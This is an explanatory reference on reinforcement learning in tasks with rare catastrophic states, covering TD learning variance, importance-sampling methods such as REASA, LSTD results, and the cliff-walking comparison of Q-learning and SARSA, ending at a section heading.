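# Learning to avoid rare catastrophic states: the cliff-walking and puddle-world tasks in reinforcement learning

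## What the learner does and what counts as a catastrophe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent tries an action, receives a number that scores the immediate result, and adjusts its later choices to collect a larger total, without being shown the right action. This works well when mistakes carry small penalties and the agent makes plenty of them, but less well when one mistake is penalized as much as a hundred ordinary steps and the agent has made it only a handful of times. Researchers study this difficulty using cliff-walking and puddle-world, two small simulated navigation tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal without entering a heavily penalized region.

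### A grid with six cells

The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) that scores taking action a in state s, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that this action leads to state s′. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

A very small grid is enough to show all of these at work:

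| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| start | pit | goal |

The state is the cell the agent is in. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The reward is −100 for a step into the pit and −1 for every other step. An episode is one attempt, from the start cell until the agent reaches the goal or falls into the pit. Moves always work as intended here, so every transition probability is 0 or 1.

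The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. The best policy goes up, right, right and down, for a return of −4. An agent that steps right from the start falls into the pit and gets −100. One that takes thirty steps to reach the goal gets −30, which is poor but much better than falling into the pit.

The methods in this reference keep a table of Q-values, one for each pair of state and action. A Q-value is the learner's estimate of the return it will get after taking that action in that state. If the agent always takes the best action afterwards, the correct entries for cell B are −2 for right, −3 for up (a wasted step against the wall), −4 for left and −100 for down. The learner starts without knowing these values and has to learn them by walking around.

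### Acting at random some of the time

The greedy choice is the action with the highest Q-value in the agent's table. Early Q-values are unreliable, so an agent that always chooses greedily might never retry an action that went badly the first time, even if that action is the best available.

The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the greedy action, and with probability ε it picks one at random from all the actions, including the greedy one. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025.

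García and Fernández point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that most exploration rules of this sort take no account of how dangerous an action is. At cell B, a random draw is as likely to send the agent down into the pit as up against the wall. On this grid, an agent that has a perfectly correct table of estimates but keeps exploring at ε = 0.1 ends up in the pit in about 5.3% of its episodes, because its random actions sometimes take it over the edge.

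### The update and its three targets

Temporal-difference (TD) learning changes the table after every step. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [target − Q(s, a)].

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the target that this one update closes. At α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way, and at α = 1 the target replaces it outright. The target itself has the form

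target = r + γ × (current estimate of the value of s′).

The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the six-cell grid it is 1, so the return is the sum of the rewards. States that end the episode have a value of zero because no reward follows them.

The target combines the observed reward r with the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. Using an existing estimate this way is called bootstrapping. It lets the learner update its table before the episode ends, but the target can be only as good as the table's entries for the next state.

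Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA differ only in how they value that next state. SARSA is named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. In the table below, a′ is an action in s′, and π(s′, a′) is the probability that the policy picks a′ in s′. The last column shows the calculation for one step of the grid, in which the agent moves right from A to B with ε = 0.1 and its stored values for B are the four given above.

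| Method | Target | Moving from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the maximum over all a′ | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| SARSA | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next | −3, −4, −5 or −101 |
| Expected SARSA | r + γ Σ π(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′), the sum over all a′ | −1 − 4.525 = −5.525 |

Q-learning values B by its best action, so the pit next to B does not affect the value. SARSA values B by the action the agent takes there. The agent usually moves right, which gives a target of −3, but with probability 0.025 it moves down, which gives a target of −101. If the old estimate for moving right from A was −3 and α is 0.1, a single update toward −101 lowers it to −12.8.

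Expected SARSA replaces the random draw of the next action with an average over all four actions, weighted by their probabilities. Its target equals the mean of the SARSA targets but varies less. Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues present this lower variance as the purpose of the method in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*. They show that the updates have no variance in a deterministic environment, which makes a step size of 1 usable. SARSA at that step size would overwrite the estimate with −101 after one bad draw. They also prove that Expected SARSA converges under the same conditions as SARSA.

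### Which policy the values describe

The values −3 and −5.525 are both correct, but for different policies. An agent that moves from A to B and acts greedily from then on will get −3, while one that may still make a random move at B has a lower expected return of −5.525.

The behaviour policy picks the agent's actions, and the target policy is the one whose value the agent is estimating. SARSA is on-policy because the two are the same, so it learns the value of what the agent does, including its random moves. Q-learning is off-policy because the agent explores while its table estimates values for a greedy policy that does not. Expected SARSA can be either, depending on which policy supplies the probabilities in its average. This reference uses the probabilities of the ε-greedy policy, which makes it on-policy. If the probabilities came from the greedy policy instead, it would be Q-learning.

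As ε goes to zero, all three targets coincide. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, caution that this agreement does not extend to the learning phase. In practice, the methods may follow different paths to convergence and end with different policies that have the same value.

Q-learning and SARSA also converge under different conditions. Q-learning finds the optimal values, however much the agent explores, if every state-action pair keeps being updated and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. SARSA reaches the optimal policy only if exploration also fades, for instance with ε = 1/t at time t. If ε stays at 0.1, SARSA tends towards the best behaviour for an agent that moves at random a tenth of the time.

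None of this affects the route in the six-cell grid, because there is only one way round the pit. It matters when the agent can choose between a short route beside the danger and a longer one further away, as in the cliff-walking task.

### Catastrophic states

A catastrophic state is one whose penalty is very large compared with that of an ordinary step, though no particular ratio marks the boundary. The pit qualifies because its penalty equals that of a hundred steps. The reward function has no separate category for danger, so the learner receives only an unusually large negative reward. A fall is one entry into a catastrophic state. Falling into the pit ends the episode, but in other tasks, such as cliff-walking, a fall sends the agent back to the start and the episode continues.

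In both versions, the simulation eventually lets the agent try again. García and Fernández repeatedly discuss a case where this doesn't happen, in which a helicopter learning to fly cannot get back into the air on its own after a crash. An environment is "ergodic" if some policy leads from any state to any other, and many risky domains are not ergodic. Falls on a grid therefore represent events that may happen only once.

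### Three senses of "rare"

People call catastrophic states rare for quite different reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

**The environment seldom produces the event.** Suppose the floor of some cell collapses once in a thousand crossings. The agent can decide whether to cross, but the transition function P determines how often the floor collapses. If the penalty for a collapse is 100, the average penalty per crossing is 0.1, and an agent that maximises average return will cross rather than take a detour of two extra steps. Crossing is right by the agent's own standard, even though it will occasionally incur the full penalty. If the penalty is 10,000, the average is 10 and the detour is worthwhile. The collapse is then a significant rare event, meaning a low-probability event that substantially changes the value of a state. García and Fernández have the smaller penalty in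 mind when they warn that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses.

**The agent seldom reaches the catastrophic state because it has learned to avoid it.** In the six-cell grid, moving down from B always leads to the pit. An agent that picks all its moves at random falls in during about 91% of its episodes, compared with 5.3% for the trained agent that explores at ε = 0.1. The environment is the same in both cases, so falls are rare only because of the policy, and they would stop being rare if the policy got worse.

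**Control of the agent rarely fails.** When it does, the agent picks one action and the system carries out another. Klima and colleagues use "significant rare events" to mean such failures in power grids, traffic networks and similar systems, where a component may break or an attacker may take it over. In the worst case, an "attack" in this report, the system executes the action with the lowest Q-value. At B, that action is moving down. If attacks occurred on one step in a hundred, an agent at B would enter the pit with probability 0.01. If the system instead executed a random action at the same rate, the probability would be 0.0025, because only one of the four directions is fatal.

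One could model failures of control as part of the environment by recording in each state who is in charge, but this would double the number of states. Klima and colleagues mention this option but don't use it. They keep the probability of an attack separate from P, as the agent's own assumption, and build it into the TD target so that the agent can prepare for failures before it has seen one, or where learning during a failure is impossible.

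A lapse of control, such as one caused by a faulty motor, can look just like an exploratory step. The designer can stop exploration by setting its rate, ε, to zero when training ends, but cannot stop lapses this way.

### Two questions, and two families of methods

The statement that an agent has learned to avoid the pit could mean that its final policy stays out, or that the agent seldom fell in while it was learning. Throughout, this reference treats whether the learned policy avoids the catastrophic state separately from how many times the agent fell during learning.

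Average return alone does not show how many steps the agent takes or how often it falls. An average of −9 could come from an agent that always takes nine safe steps, or from one that takes about four steps and falls in one episode out of twenty. The result also depends on whether the experimenter leaves exploration on when evaluating the final policy. With correct Q-values and exploration off, the agent in the six-cell grid never falls.

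García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as maximising expected return in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Their classification of methods distinguishes learning from deployment more clearly than this definition does, because it groups methods by what they change.

One family of methods changes the objective. Some evaluate a policy by its worst possible return, even if that return is highly unlikely. Risk-sensitive methods subtract a penalty for risk from the expected return, and may measure risk by the variance of the return or the probability of reaching an error state. Constrained methods maximise expected return within set limits, such as a maximum variance. Others use measures from finance, such as value-at-risk.

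The other family of methods keeps the objective the same and changes how the agent explores. These methods may give the agent outside knowledge through good initial values, demonstrations from which it derives a policy, or advice from a teacher during learning. Or they may use a measure of risk to change how likely the agent is to try each action.

The distinction between the families is loose. García and Fernández acknowledge that a new objective also changes how the agent explores, and they place a method in the exploration family only if it leaves the objective unchanged. Klima and colleagues place their method between two of the survey's categories, worst-case methods for uncertain models and methods that weigh return against risk. Both categories belong to the family that changes the objective.

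As a first approximation, it seems fair to match the families to the two questions: the objective to the final policy, and exploration to the falls during learning. The match is only approximate because an agent with a safer objective can still fall many times before it learns a cautious policy. One method in the survey, by Geibel and Wysotzki, penalises the probability of ending in an error state and estimates that probability by TD learning. The agent has to enter error states repeatedly before the estimate is reliable.

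The helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition was scored only on performance after the learning phase. The winning entry started from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, which also spared it crashes. García and Fernández argue that crashes during learning matter too when a real robot has to learn while it operates. They add that such crashes are impossible to rule out completely in a high-risk environment without outside knowledge, because an agent that explores at random has to enter a bad state before it can mark it as bad.

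## Why rare, severe outcomes slow temporal-difference learning

TD updates work well when most targets lie near the average. When a severe event is rare, almost every target is zero and a few are very large, so the learner never observes a target equal to the average. This problem is clearest for events that the environment produces, such as the collapsing floor.

### One event in a thousand visits

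Suppose that an episode ends after a visit to some state, with a reward of −1,000 with probability p = 0.001 and a reward of 0 otherwise. The state's true value is 0.001 × (−1,000) = −1. Because the episode ends there, the learning target is the reward just received.

The TD update is easier to follow here in a rearranged form:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × target.

With α = 0.1 and an old estimate of 0, one event moves the estimate to 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, a hundred times the true cost. Each later visit without an event has a target of 0, so it multiplies the estimate by 0.9. After 44 such visits, the estimate is 100 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.97, just below the true cost, and it keeps falling towards zero.

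The estimate is too high only if an event occurred very recently, which is true on about 4% of visits (1 − 0.999⁴⁴). On the other 96% it is too low, and usually practically zero, since events are a thousand visits apart on average. The estimate averages the correct value of 1 over many visits, but it lies between half and double that value on only slightly more than 1% of them.

A smaller step size makes the swings smaller and the learning slower. The cost of a single visit has a variance of 1,000² × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999. Once the estimate has settled into its long-run pattern, each update leaves its variance unchanged, so

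Var(estimate) = (1 − α)² Var(estimate) + α² × 999,

which gives Var(estimate) = 999 α / (2 − α). The square root of this is the typical error in the table.

| Step size α | Shift caused by one event | Event-free visits until 1% of the shift remains | Typical error (true cost is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 44 | 7.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 459 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 4,603 | 0.71 |
| 0.00002 | 0.02 | about 230,000 | 0.10 |

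Only the smallest step size brings the typical error down to 10%, but with it the learner needs about 230,000 visits to remove 99% of the error in its initial estimate.

Expected SARSA doesn't solve this problem, because it removes only the noise from the agent's own random moves. Here the noise comes from the environment, so the target still jumps by 1,000 when the event occurs.

### The price of a plain average

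A learner can also shrink the step size as it goes. If α = 1/n on the nth visit, the estimate is the average penalty per visit so far. After N visits, this estimate has a standard deviation of √(999/N), which is also its relative error because the true average is 1. A relative error of 0.1 therefore requires about 100,000 visits, during which the learner meets the event about a hundred times. For any small p, the same accuracy requires roughly 100/p visits. The size of the penalty doesn't affect this number, because doubling the penalty doubles both the error and the quantity being estimated.

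Frank (2009), in the McGill University master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, derives the same rule with a stricter criterion, a 95% confidence interval of at most ±10%. This multiplies the required number of visits by 1.96², to about 384,000 for p = 0.001 and several hundred million for p = 10⁻⁶.

A learner often needs many visits to encounter the event even once. It has a 37% chance of seeing no event in its first 1,000 visits, and it needs about 2,300 visits for a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

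The same arithmetic applies to systems much larger than a table of Q-values. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, seeing one failure takes about 2,800 trial runs on average, and seeing a hundred takes about 280,000. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimated values, face a similar limit. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if all the reward comes from an event of probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of a sampled update is at most √p, which is about 0.03 for p = 0.001.

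Estimating how bad the worst outcomes are is even harder than estimating their average loss. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses extreme value theory for this because so few observations of the worst outcomes are available.

### What the swings do to the agent's choices

So far the agent has only observed outcomes. Suppose it can now avoid the risky state by accepting a certain penalty of 0.5, which is the better choice because the risky state's penalty averages 1. The agent is given the exact penalty of the safe option and learns the average penalty of the risky one with α = 0.1. It explores with ε = 0.1, so on one visit in twenty it takes the option it currently estimates to be worse.

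While the estimate for the risky option is near zero, the agent takes that option on 95% of its visits, and the event occurs after about 1,050 visits on average. The estimate then jumps to 100, and the agent switches to the safe option, trying the risky one only when it explores. The agent switches back once the estimate falls below 0.5, which takes 51 tries of the risky option without the event, or about 1,020 visits, and the cycle repeats.

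The agent therefore makes the wrong choice for roughly half of its training, however long that lasts. Whether the final policy avoids the danger depends on where in the cycle training stops. The agent forgets because a constant step size gives recent experience most of the weight. This differs from the forgetting that may occur in a neural network when later training overwrites what it learned earlier.

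Bootstrapping adds a delay for states further back. Suppose a corridor cell always leads to the risky state, and the agent walks this route repeatedly after an event. On each pass, the corridor cell's estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the risky state's estimate, which is itself decaying. After k passes, the corridor cell's estimate is 10 × k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. It peaks at about 39 on the ninth or tenth pass, less than half the risky state's estimate just after the event.

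### Raising the event rate in a simulator

An obvious remedy for the shortage of rare events is to produce more of them. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) do this in a simulator in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, then correct for the distortion this causes.

They treat the environment as a mixture of two sets of transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = (1 − p(s)) f(s′ | s, a) + p(s) g(s′ | s).

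The next state usually comes from f, the normal dynamics, which depend on the agent's action. With a small probability p(s), it comes instead from g, which doesn't depend on the action, such as when a gust of wind rolls a robot over.

A set of states counts as a rare-event set if it meets three conditions. First, the agent's actions never lead into it under f, which excludes the pit in the six-cell grid because an agent can walk into it. Second, the environment can force the agent into it, so g gives some of its states a positive probability from at least one state. Third, leaving the rare transitions out of the model would substantially change the value of at least one state under the policy in question, which excludes infrequent events that have little effect on value.

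The correction uses importance sampling, a standard simulation technique that estimates an average under one distribution from samples drawn from another. It multiplies each sampled result by its true probability divided by the probability of drawing it. If the simulator produces the rare event with probability q instead of its true probability p, each rare event gets the weight p/q and each ordinary step gets (1 − p)/(1 − q).

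If an ordinary visit in the earlier example carries a penalty of 1, the true average is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.999. When the event probability is raised to q = 0.5, an event has a weight of 0.002 and contributes 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, while an ordinary visit has a weight of 1.998 and contributes 1.998. Both values are within 0.001 of the true average, so a handful of visits gives as accurate an estimate as many thousands would at the original probability.

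This works so well because q = 0.5 is close to the ideal rate, which samples events and ordinary visits in proportion to their shares of the average cost. Each accounts for about half. A poorly chosen q makes the estimate worse. At q = 0.999, the estimate would include too few ordinary visits, and each would have a weight of 999.

The learner doesn't know the shares in advance, so the algorithm estimates them as it runs. Frank and colleagues name it REASA, for rare event adaptive stochastic approximation. In the version with a table of state values it proceeds as follows:

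1. Start with an equal chance of a rare event and an ordinary step, q(s) = 1/2, in every state.
2. In state s, choose an action by the fixed policy, and let the simulator produce a rare event with probability q(s).
3. Multiply the TD target by the weight, p/q or (1 − p)/(1 − q), and update the value of s towards the result.
4. Keep two running averages for s: p times the unweighted target over the rare events, and (1 − p) times the unweighted target over the ordinary steps.
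5. Set q(s) to the size of the first average divided by the sum of the two sizes, keeping it a little away from 0 and 1 so that neither kind of step disappears.

Frank and colleagues prove that the estimated values converge to the true ones under the usual technical conditions. An earlier algorithm, ASA, adapts all the transition probabilities instead of one, but it requires a complete model and the ability to change every part of it.

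### Random chains and a telephone network

The first test used randomly generated chains of ten ordinary states and one rare-event state. The probability of the rare event was 0.001 from each ordinary state. The comparison method was TD(λ), a form of TD learning in which each correction also updates recently visited states, to a degree set by λ.

TD(λ) received 2,300 real steps for every step of REASA and ASA, the number needed for a 90% chance of at least one event. Over the 5,000 steps of the comparison, it therefore used 11.5 million transitions, while the other two used 5,000 each. REASA and ASA still had lower errors, averaged over 70 runs. Their curves were nearly indistinguishable, so REASA lost almost nothing by controlling only the event rate.

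The rare event in these chains was a large positive reward, because ASA cannot handle negative rewards. Its mean was 10,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. The sign makes no difference to estimating a value, but the agent had nothing to avoid, and the experiment measures only the accuracy of the estimates.

In the second test, which has a real penalty, a simulated agent runs a telecommunications network of ten North American cities. Nine links join the cities in a tree, so a single broken link cuts some cities off from the rest. An hour of undelivered traffic costs 200 times the profit from a day of delivered traffic. The agent follows a fixed rule, adding capacity to a link when it is 90% full, and the task is to estimate the rule's value. One episode covers ten simulated years.

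Frank and colleagues put the probability that at least one of the nine links fails on a given day at 0.00896. REASA raised it to 0.155, about 17 times as high, which means each link fails about every 54 days. (The lower figure doesn't quite fit the stated failure rate of once in 1,460 days per link, which gives about 0.0061; it fits a rate of once in 1,000 days.) REASA's value estimate settled quickly, while the TD(λ) estimate fluctuated widely and needed longer runs to reach the same value.

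At a daily probability of 0.00896, an ordinary ten-year episode contains about 33 days with a failure, so TD(λ) had enough events to learn from, unlike on the random chains. Rewards ranged from about −10⁷ to 10⁵, and each failure threw the estimate far off, which is more like the problem in the step-size table. The saving matters because the simulator must reroute all the traffic for every simulated day.

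### What the method assumes

REASA requires a simulator in which the experimenter can change the rate of rare events, as well as knowledge of the true rate p and of which states belong to the rare-event set. The events must also be independent of the agent's current action. Raising the failure rate in a real network or robot would mean causing more failures, so the method can be used for these systems only through a simulator. It improves accuracy by simulating more catastrophes and does not reduce the number the learner encounters.

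The proofs and the two experiments above also concern evaluating a fixed policy. Frank tried the method on the harder problem of finding a good policy by building it into SARSA and letting the agent design the ten-city network itself. The result was almost the same as ordinary SARSA's, with slightly lower variance.

Frank's explanation rests on the third condition in the definition. The agent first learned to build very large networks and then to prune them. In a densely connected network, traffic can take another route when a link fails, so a failure does almost no harm and barely changes the value. Link failures therefore met the definition of rare events for the tree, but not for most of the networks the agent was considering. Frank concludes that the task was unsuitable and that other control problems might still benefit. The result shows that an event can become harmless or dangerous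 as the policy changes, and that a sampling rate tuned for one policy may be useless for the next.

The weights can also cause problems over long runs because they multiply. At p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, twenty ordinary steps in a row occur in about one in a million runs, with a combined weight of about a million. The tabular form of REASA limits this by weighting each target separately. *Importance sampling with unbounded random stopping times* (2026) calls the reweighting of very long trajectories "a real challenge" in molecular simulation and looks for schemes that avoid it.

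The gains can be very large with a well-chosen sampling distribution, and researchers now use the technique on language models too. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its most verifiable settings, the average efficiency gain over direct sampling was more than 800 times for outputs with probabilities below 10⁻⁷.

### When bootstrapping makes rare events easier

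Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, find that a form of TD learning can need far less data than Monte Carlo estimation, which averages the outcomes of complete runs. This result requires no change to the event rate, whereas the evidence above suggests that TD learning is badly suited to rare events unless someone alters the simulator.

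For example, suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps in succession, each with probability 0.1, and that the run ends safely if any step fails to occur. The catastrophe then has probability 0.001, and Monte Carlo estimation needs about 100,000 runs to estimate this with a relative error of 10%. The learner can instead estimate the three step probabilities separately and multiply them. With N trials of each step, each estimate has a relative error of 3/√N, and their product has a relative error of about 5.2/√N. An error of 10% therefore requires 2,700 trials of each step, or 8,100 in all. The last step should occur in only about 270 of its trials, and the learner never needs to see a whole run from beginning to end.

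The advantage depends on where the observations start. If every run begins at the first step, only one in a hundred reaches the third, and the advantage disappears. For example, if 100,000 runs produce 10,000 successes at the first step, 1,000 at the second and 100 at the third, the three fractions are 10,000/100,000, 1,000/10,000 and 100/1,000. Their product is 100/100,000, the same as the plain average.

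Cheng and Weare study least-squares TD (LSTD), which uses no step size. It estimates from observed transitions how often each state leads to each other state, then solves the resulting equations for all the values at once. Their test case is a process that moves only between neighbouring states on a line of n states. It tends to linger in the middle and near the two ends, and the time it takes to leave the middle grows exponentially with n. Among other quantities, they estimate the probability of reaching the far end before the near end. For a process that starts beside the near end, this probability shrinks exponentially as n grows.

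The relative error of Monte Carlo estimation rose exponentially with n. For LSTD, the variance relative to the square of the true value grew more slowly than n³, so observing a number of transitions proportional to n³ was enough to keep the relative error bounded. Cheng and Weare prove a bound of this order for a wider class of processes.

The proof requires conditions that the small example meets. Every state must be the starting point of a reasonable share of the observations. Steps that are not rare must connect the states, and long jumps must be very unlikely. In the line of states, each move to a neighbour has a probability of at least 0.13, however large n is. When Cheng and Weare instead drew the starting states in proportion to how often the process visits them, LSTD's errors grew exponentially too. With 80 states, LSTD usually produced no estimate because some states never occurred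 as starting points.

In Frank and colleagues' random chains, the process jumps straight from an ordinary state into the rare-event state with probability 0.001. There are no intermediate states from which a learner could estimate how likely the jump is, or which would split its probability into the larger probabilities of successive steps. The learner therefore has to wait for the jump or have the simulator produce it. This is compatible with the other result, which concerns catastrophes that develop gradually and can be observed at every stage.

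Pan and Schölkopf (2026) prove in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* that, in the long run, the variance of TD estimates is no greater than that of Monte Carlo estimates from the same number of runs per update. TD can reduce variance by pooling data. When runs from one state continue into several different states, TD averages the estimates for those states, which were built from other runs, and so uses more data than the learner has just collected. If all the runs lead to the same next state, there is no extra data to pool and the two variances can be equal.

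In Pan and Schölkopf's experiments on a loop of eight states, TD learning did no better in the long run than Monte Carlo estimation when the transitions were deterministic. Adding a 25% chance of staying in the same state lowered TD's error. Their proof assumes that the learner samples states independently or updates all of them together, and they leave open how far it extends to an agent that learns from the sequence of states it visits.

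Other recent work also exploits gradual routes to rare outcomes. Frost, Li and Harris (2025), in *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, use TD learning to predict patients' deaths. They reason that changes in a patient's condition may be a less variable guide than the final outcome alone. Du, He and Zhang (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, combine the two remedies by estimating the same sort of probability as Cheng and Weare and using the estimate to steer simulated trajectories towards the event.

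The encouraging results for LSTD may not apply to Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, which are online methods that adjust one entry after each step. Cheng and Weare did not analyse online TD, but they expect it to converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. An online learner can also seldom choose its starting states. It collects data wherever its policy takes it, so as it gets better at avoiding danger, it observes the states leading to that danger less often.

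## The cliff-walking task and the two paths it separates

Unlike the six-cell grid, the cliff-walking task has several paths around the danger, and Q-learning and SARSA learn different ones. The task is Example 6.6 in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which uses it to contrast off-policy with on-policy learning.

### The grid and its three routes

The grid has four rows and twelve columns. The start (S) is at the bottom left, the goal (G) is at the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are the cliff (C).

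```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .    top row
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .    middle row
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .    edge row
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The agent moves up, down, left or right, and its moves are deterministic. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted. *Cliff Walking*, the task's documentation in Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments, counts 37 cells from which the agent can act: the 36 cells of the upper three rows and the start.

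There are three main routes. Along the edge row, the agent goes up once, right eleven times and down once, which takes 13 steps. The middle row takes 15 steps and the top row 17, so the returns are −13, −15 and −17. An agent that makes no random moves never falls off the cliff on any of these routes, so its best route is along the edge.

### Why Q-learning learns the edge

The columns are numbered 0 to 11 from the left. In the edge-row cell in column 5, the correct Q-values for an agent that acts greedily after this move are −7 for right, −9 for up, −9 for left and −113 for down. The value for down combines the penalty of 100 with the 13 steps the agent then needs to reach the goal from the start.

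Q-learning values the cell in column 5 by its highest entry, −7, so the target for stepping into it from column 4 is −1 − 7 = −8. Exploration will sometimes send the agent over the edge from column 5, but each fall changes only the entry for moving down. That entry is not the maximum, so the falls have no effect on the value of walking along the edge.

If the table starts at zero, an action the agent has tried soon has a lower Q-value than one it hasn't, because every reward is negative. The agent therefore tries nearly every action, including the move down from most of the edge cells. Once it has found the goal, correct values spread backwards from there over many episodes, until "right" has the highest Q-value all along the edge row.

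The agent may take a more cautious route before reaching this result. The course slides for McGill's *Lecture 10* reproduce an explanation by van Seijen and colleagues, who noticed that Q-learning did best early in training with a step size slightly below 1, although its targets involve no randomness. They suggest that Q-learning first finds a route that detours away from the cliff and then shortens it, which brings the agent closer to the edge. The shorter route is better for a greedy agent but worse for one that is still exploring, so the return during training can fall as the agent's value estimates improve.

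Q-learning can find the shortest route even when it explores heavily. In *Temporal Second Difference Traces*, Bloch (2011) trained it on a similar cliff with ε fixed at 0.3. In all 30 training runs, the learned policy was optimal from each of the 49 starting cells he checked. Bloch notes, however, that the learned actions may be risky for an agent that still explores.

### Why SARSA moves away

SARSA values the next cell by the action the agent takes there. Suppose its table holds the greedy values above, and the agent steps right from column 4 to column 5. Usually the agent next chooses to move right again, and the target is −8. One time in forty, it explores by choosing to move down, and the target is −1 − 113 = −114.

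With α = 0.1, that single update lowers the value of moving right in column 4 from −8 to −18.6. Moving up from column 4 still has a value of −10, so it is now the greedy choice, and it takes the agent away from the edge one cell before the place where it fell.

This also takes a long time to reverse. If nothing else in the table changes, the entry needs 16 ordinary updates to climb above −10 again. The agent now moves right from column 4 only when it picks that move while exploring, about once in forty visits, so 16 updates take roughly 640 visits.

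One unlucky draw could be misleading, but here the average points the same way. Expected SARSA's target for the step into column 5 is

−1 + 0.925 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−9 − 9 − 113) = −10.75,

which is 2.75 lower than Q-learning's. Summed over the ten edge cells beside the cliff, the difference is about 28. The same sum for the middle row is about 1, because a random step down from there does no harm on its own. The middle route takes only two more steps, so it is clearly better for an agent that explores at this rate.

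SARSA's best choice between the middle and top rows is less obvious and depends on ε. From the middle row, the agent falls only if it makes two bad moves, for instance two random steps down in a row. The probability of that is 0.025² = 0.000625 at each of ten cells, or about 0.006 for the whole crossing, which lowers the expected return by about 0.7 per episode. The top route removes most of this risk but adds two steps, so the middle route is slightly better at ε = 0.1. With more exploration, the top route becomes better because the risk of two bad moves grows with the square of ε.

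A SARSA agent with a constant step size may take the top row anyway, because a few unlucky updates are enough to make its value estimates for the middle row too low. Sutton and Barto say only that SARSA's route goes through "the upper part of the grid", which could mean either row.

### What exploration costs on each route

At ε = 0.1, any particular wrong move has a probability of 0.025. On the edge route, eleven cells are one wrong move away from the cliff: the ten edge cells above it, where the wrong move is down, and the start, where it is right. If the agent's other random moves are treated as harmless and ignored, the probability of crossing without a fall is

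0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.757,

or about 76%. After a fall the agent begins again from the start with the same chances. The expected number of falls before it reaches the goal is therefore (1 − 0.757)/0.757 ≈ 0.32.

On the middle and top routes, the start is the only cell from which a single wrong move leads into the cliff. The following figures assume ε = 0.1 and ignore harmless detours and pairs of bad moves.

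| Route | Return without exploration | Cells one move from the cliff | Chance of no fall | Falls per completed episode | Average return while exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | −13 | 11 | 76% | 0.32 | about −47 |
| Middle | −15 | 1 | 97.5% | 0.026 | about −18 |
| Top | −17 | 1 | 97.5% | 0.026 | about −20 |

Ignoring the detours makes little difference. The McGill slides also describe a grid of similar size without a cliff, where SARSA still explores at ε = 0.1 after learning the best route. Its episodes average about 17 steps, two more than the minimum of 15.

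Over a thousand episodes, an agent that has learned the edge route and keeps exploring will fall about 320 times, while one on the middle route will fall about 30 times, including falls caused by pairs of bad moves. This is why SARSA collects more reward per episode than Q-learning in Sutton and Barto's graph, which covers 500 episodes at ε = 0.1. In the edition that the slides reproduce, the graph shows a single run smoothed over ten episodes at a time, so the arithmetic is better evidence than the curve. Later results average many runs, both for the first 100 episodes and for 100,000 episodes.

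Both learned policies avoid the cliff once exploration is off. Q-learning's agent then gets a return of −13, and SARSA's gets −15 or −17 because its path is a few steps longer. On this grid, the common description of SARSA as the safer method therefore holds only during training.

### How little exploration makes the edge worthwhile

The edge route saves two steps compared with the middle route, but it passes ten more cells from which one wrong move leads into the cliff. The agent makes that move with probability ε/4 in each of them. If a fall costs 100, the two routes are equally good when

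10 × (ε/4) × 100 = 2,

which gives ε = 0.008. Below this rate the edge is the better route even for an agent that explores, and above it the middle row is better.

A fall reduces the return by slightly more than the penalty alone, because the agent also loses its progress. From column c, moving down instead of right reduces it by 101 + c, which averages 106.5 over the ten cells. This lowers the threshold to about 0.0075. The usual setting of ε = 0.1 is thirteen times as high, which is why the two methods differ so clearly on this task.

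For a cliff of n cells and a penalty of D for falling, the path along the edge is worth using only if the exploring agent's ε is below roughly 8/(nD). Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 on the 10-cell cliff lowers this threshold to about 0.0008.

### When exploration fades

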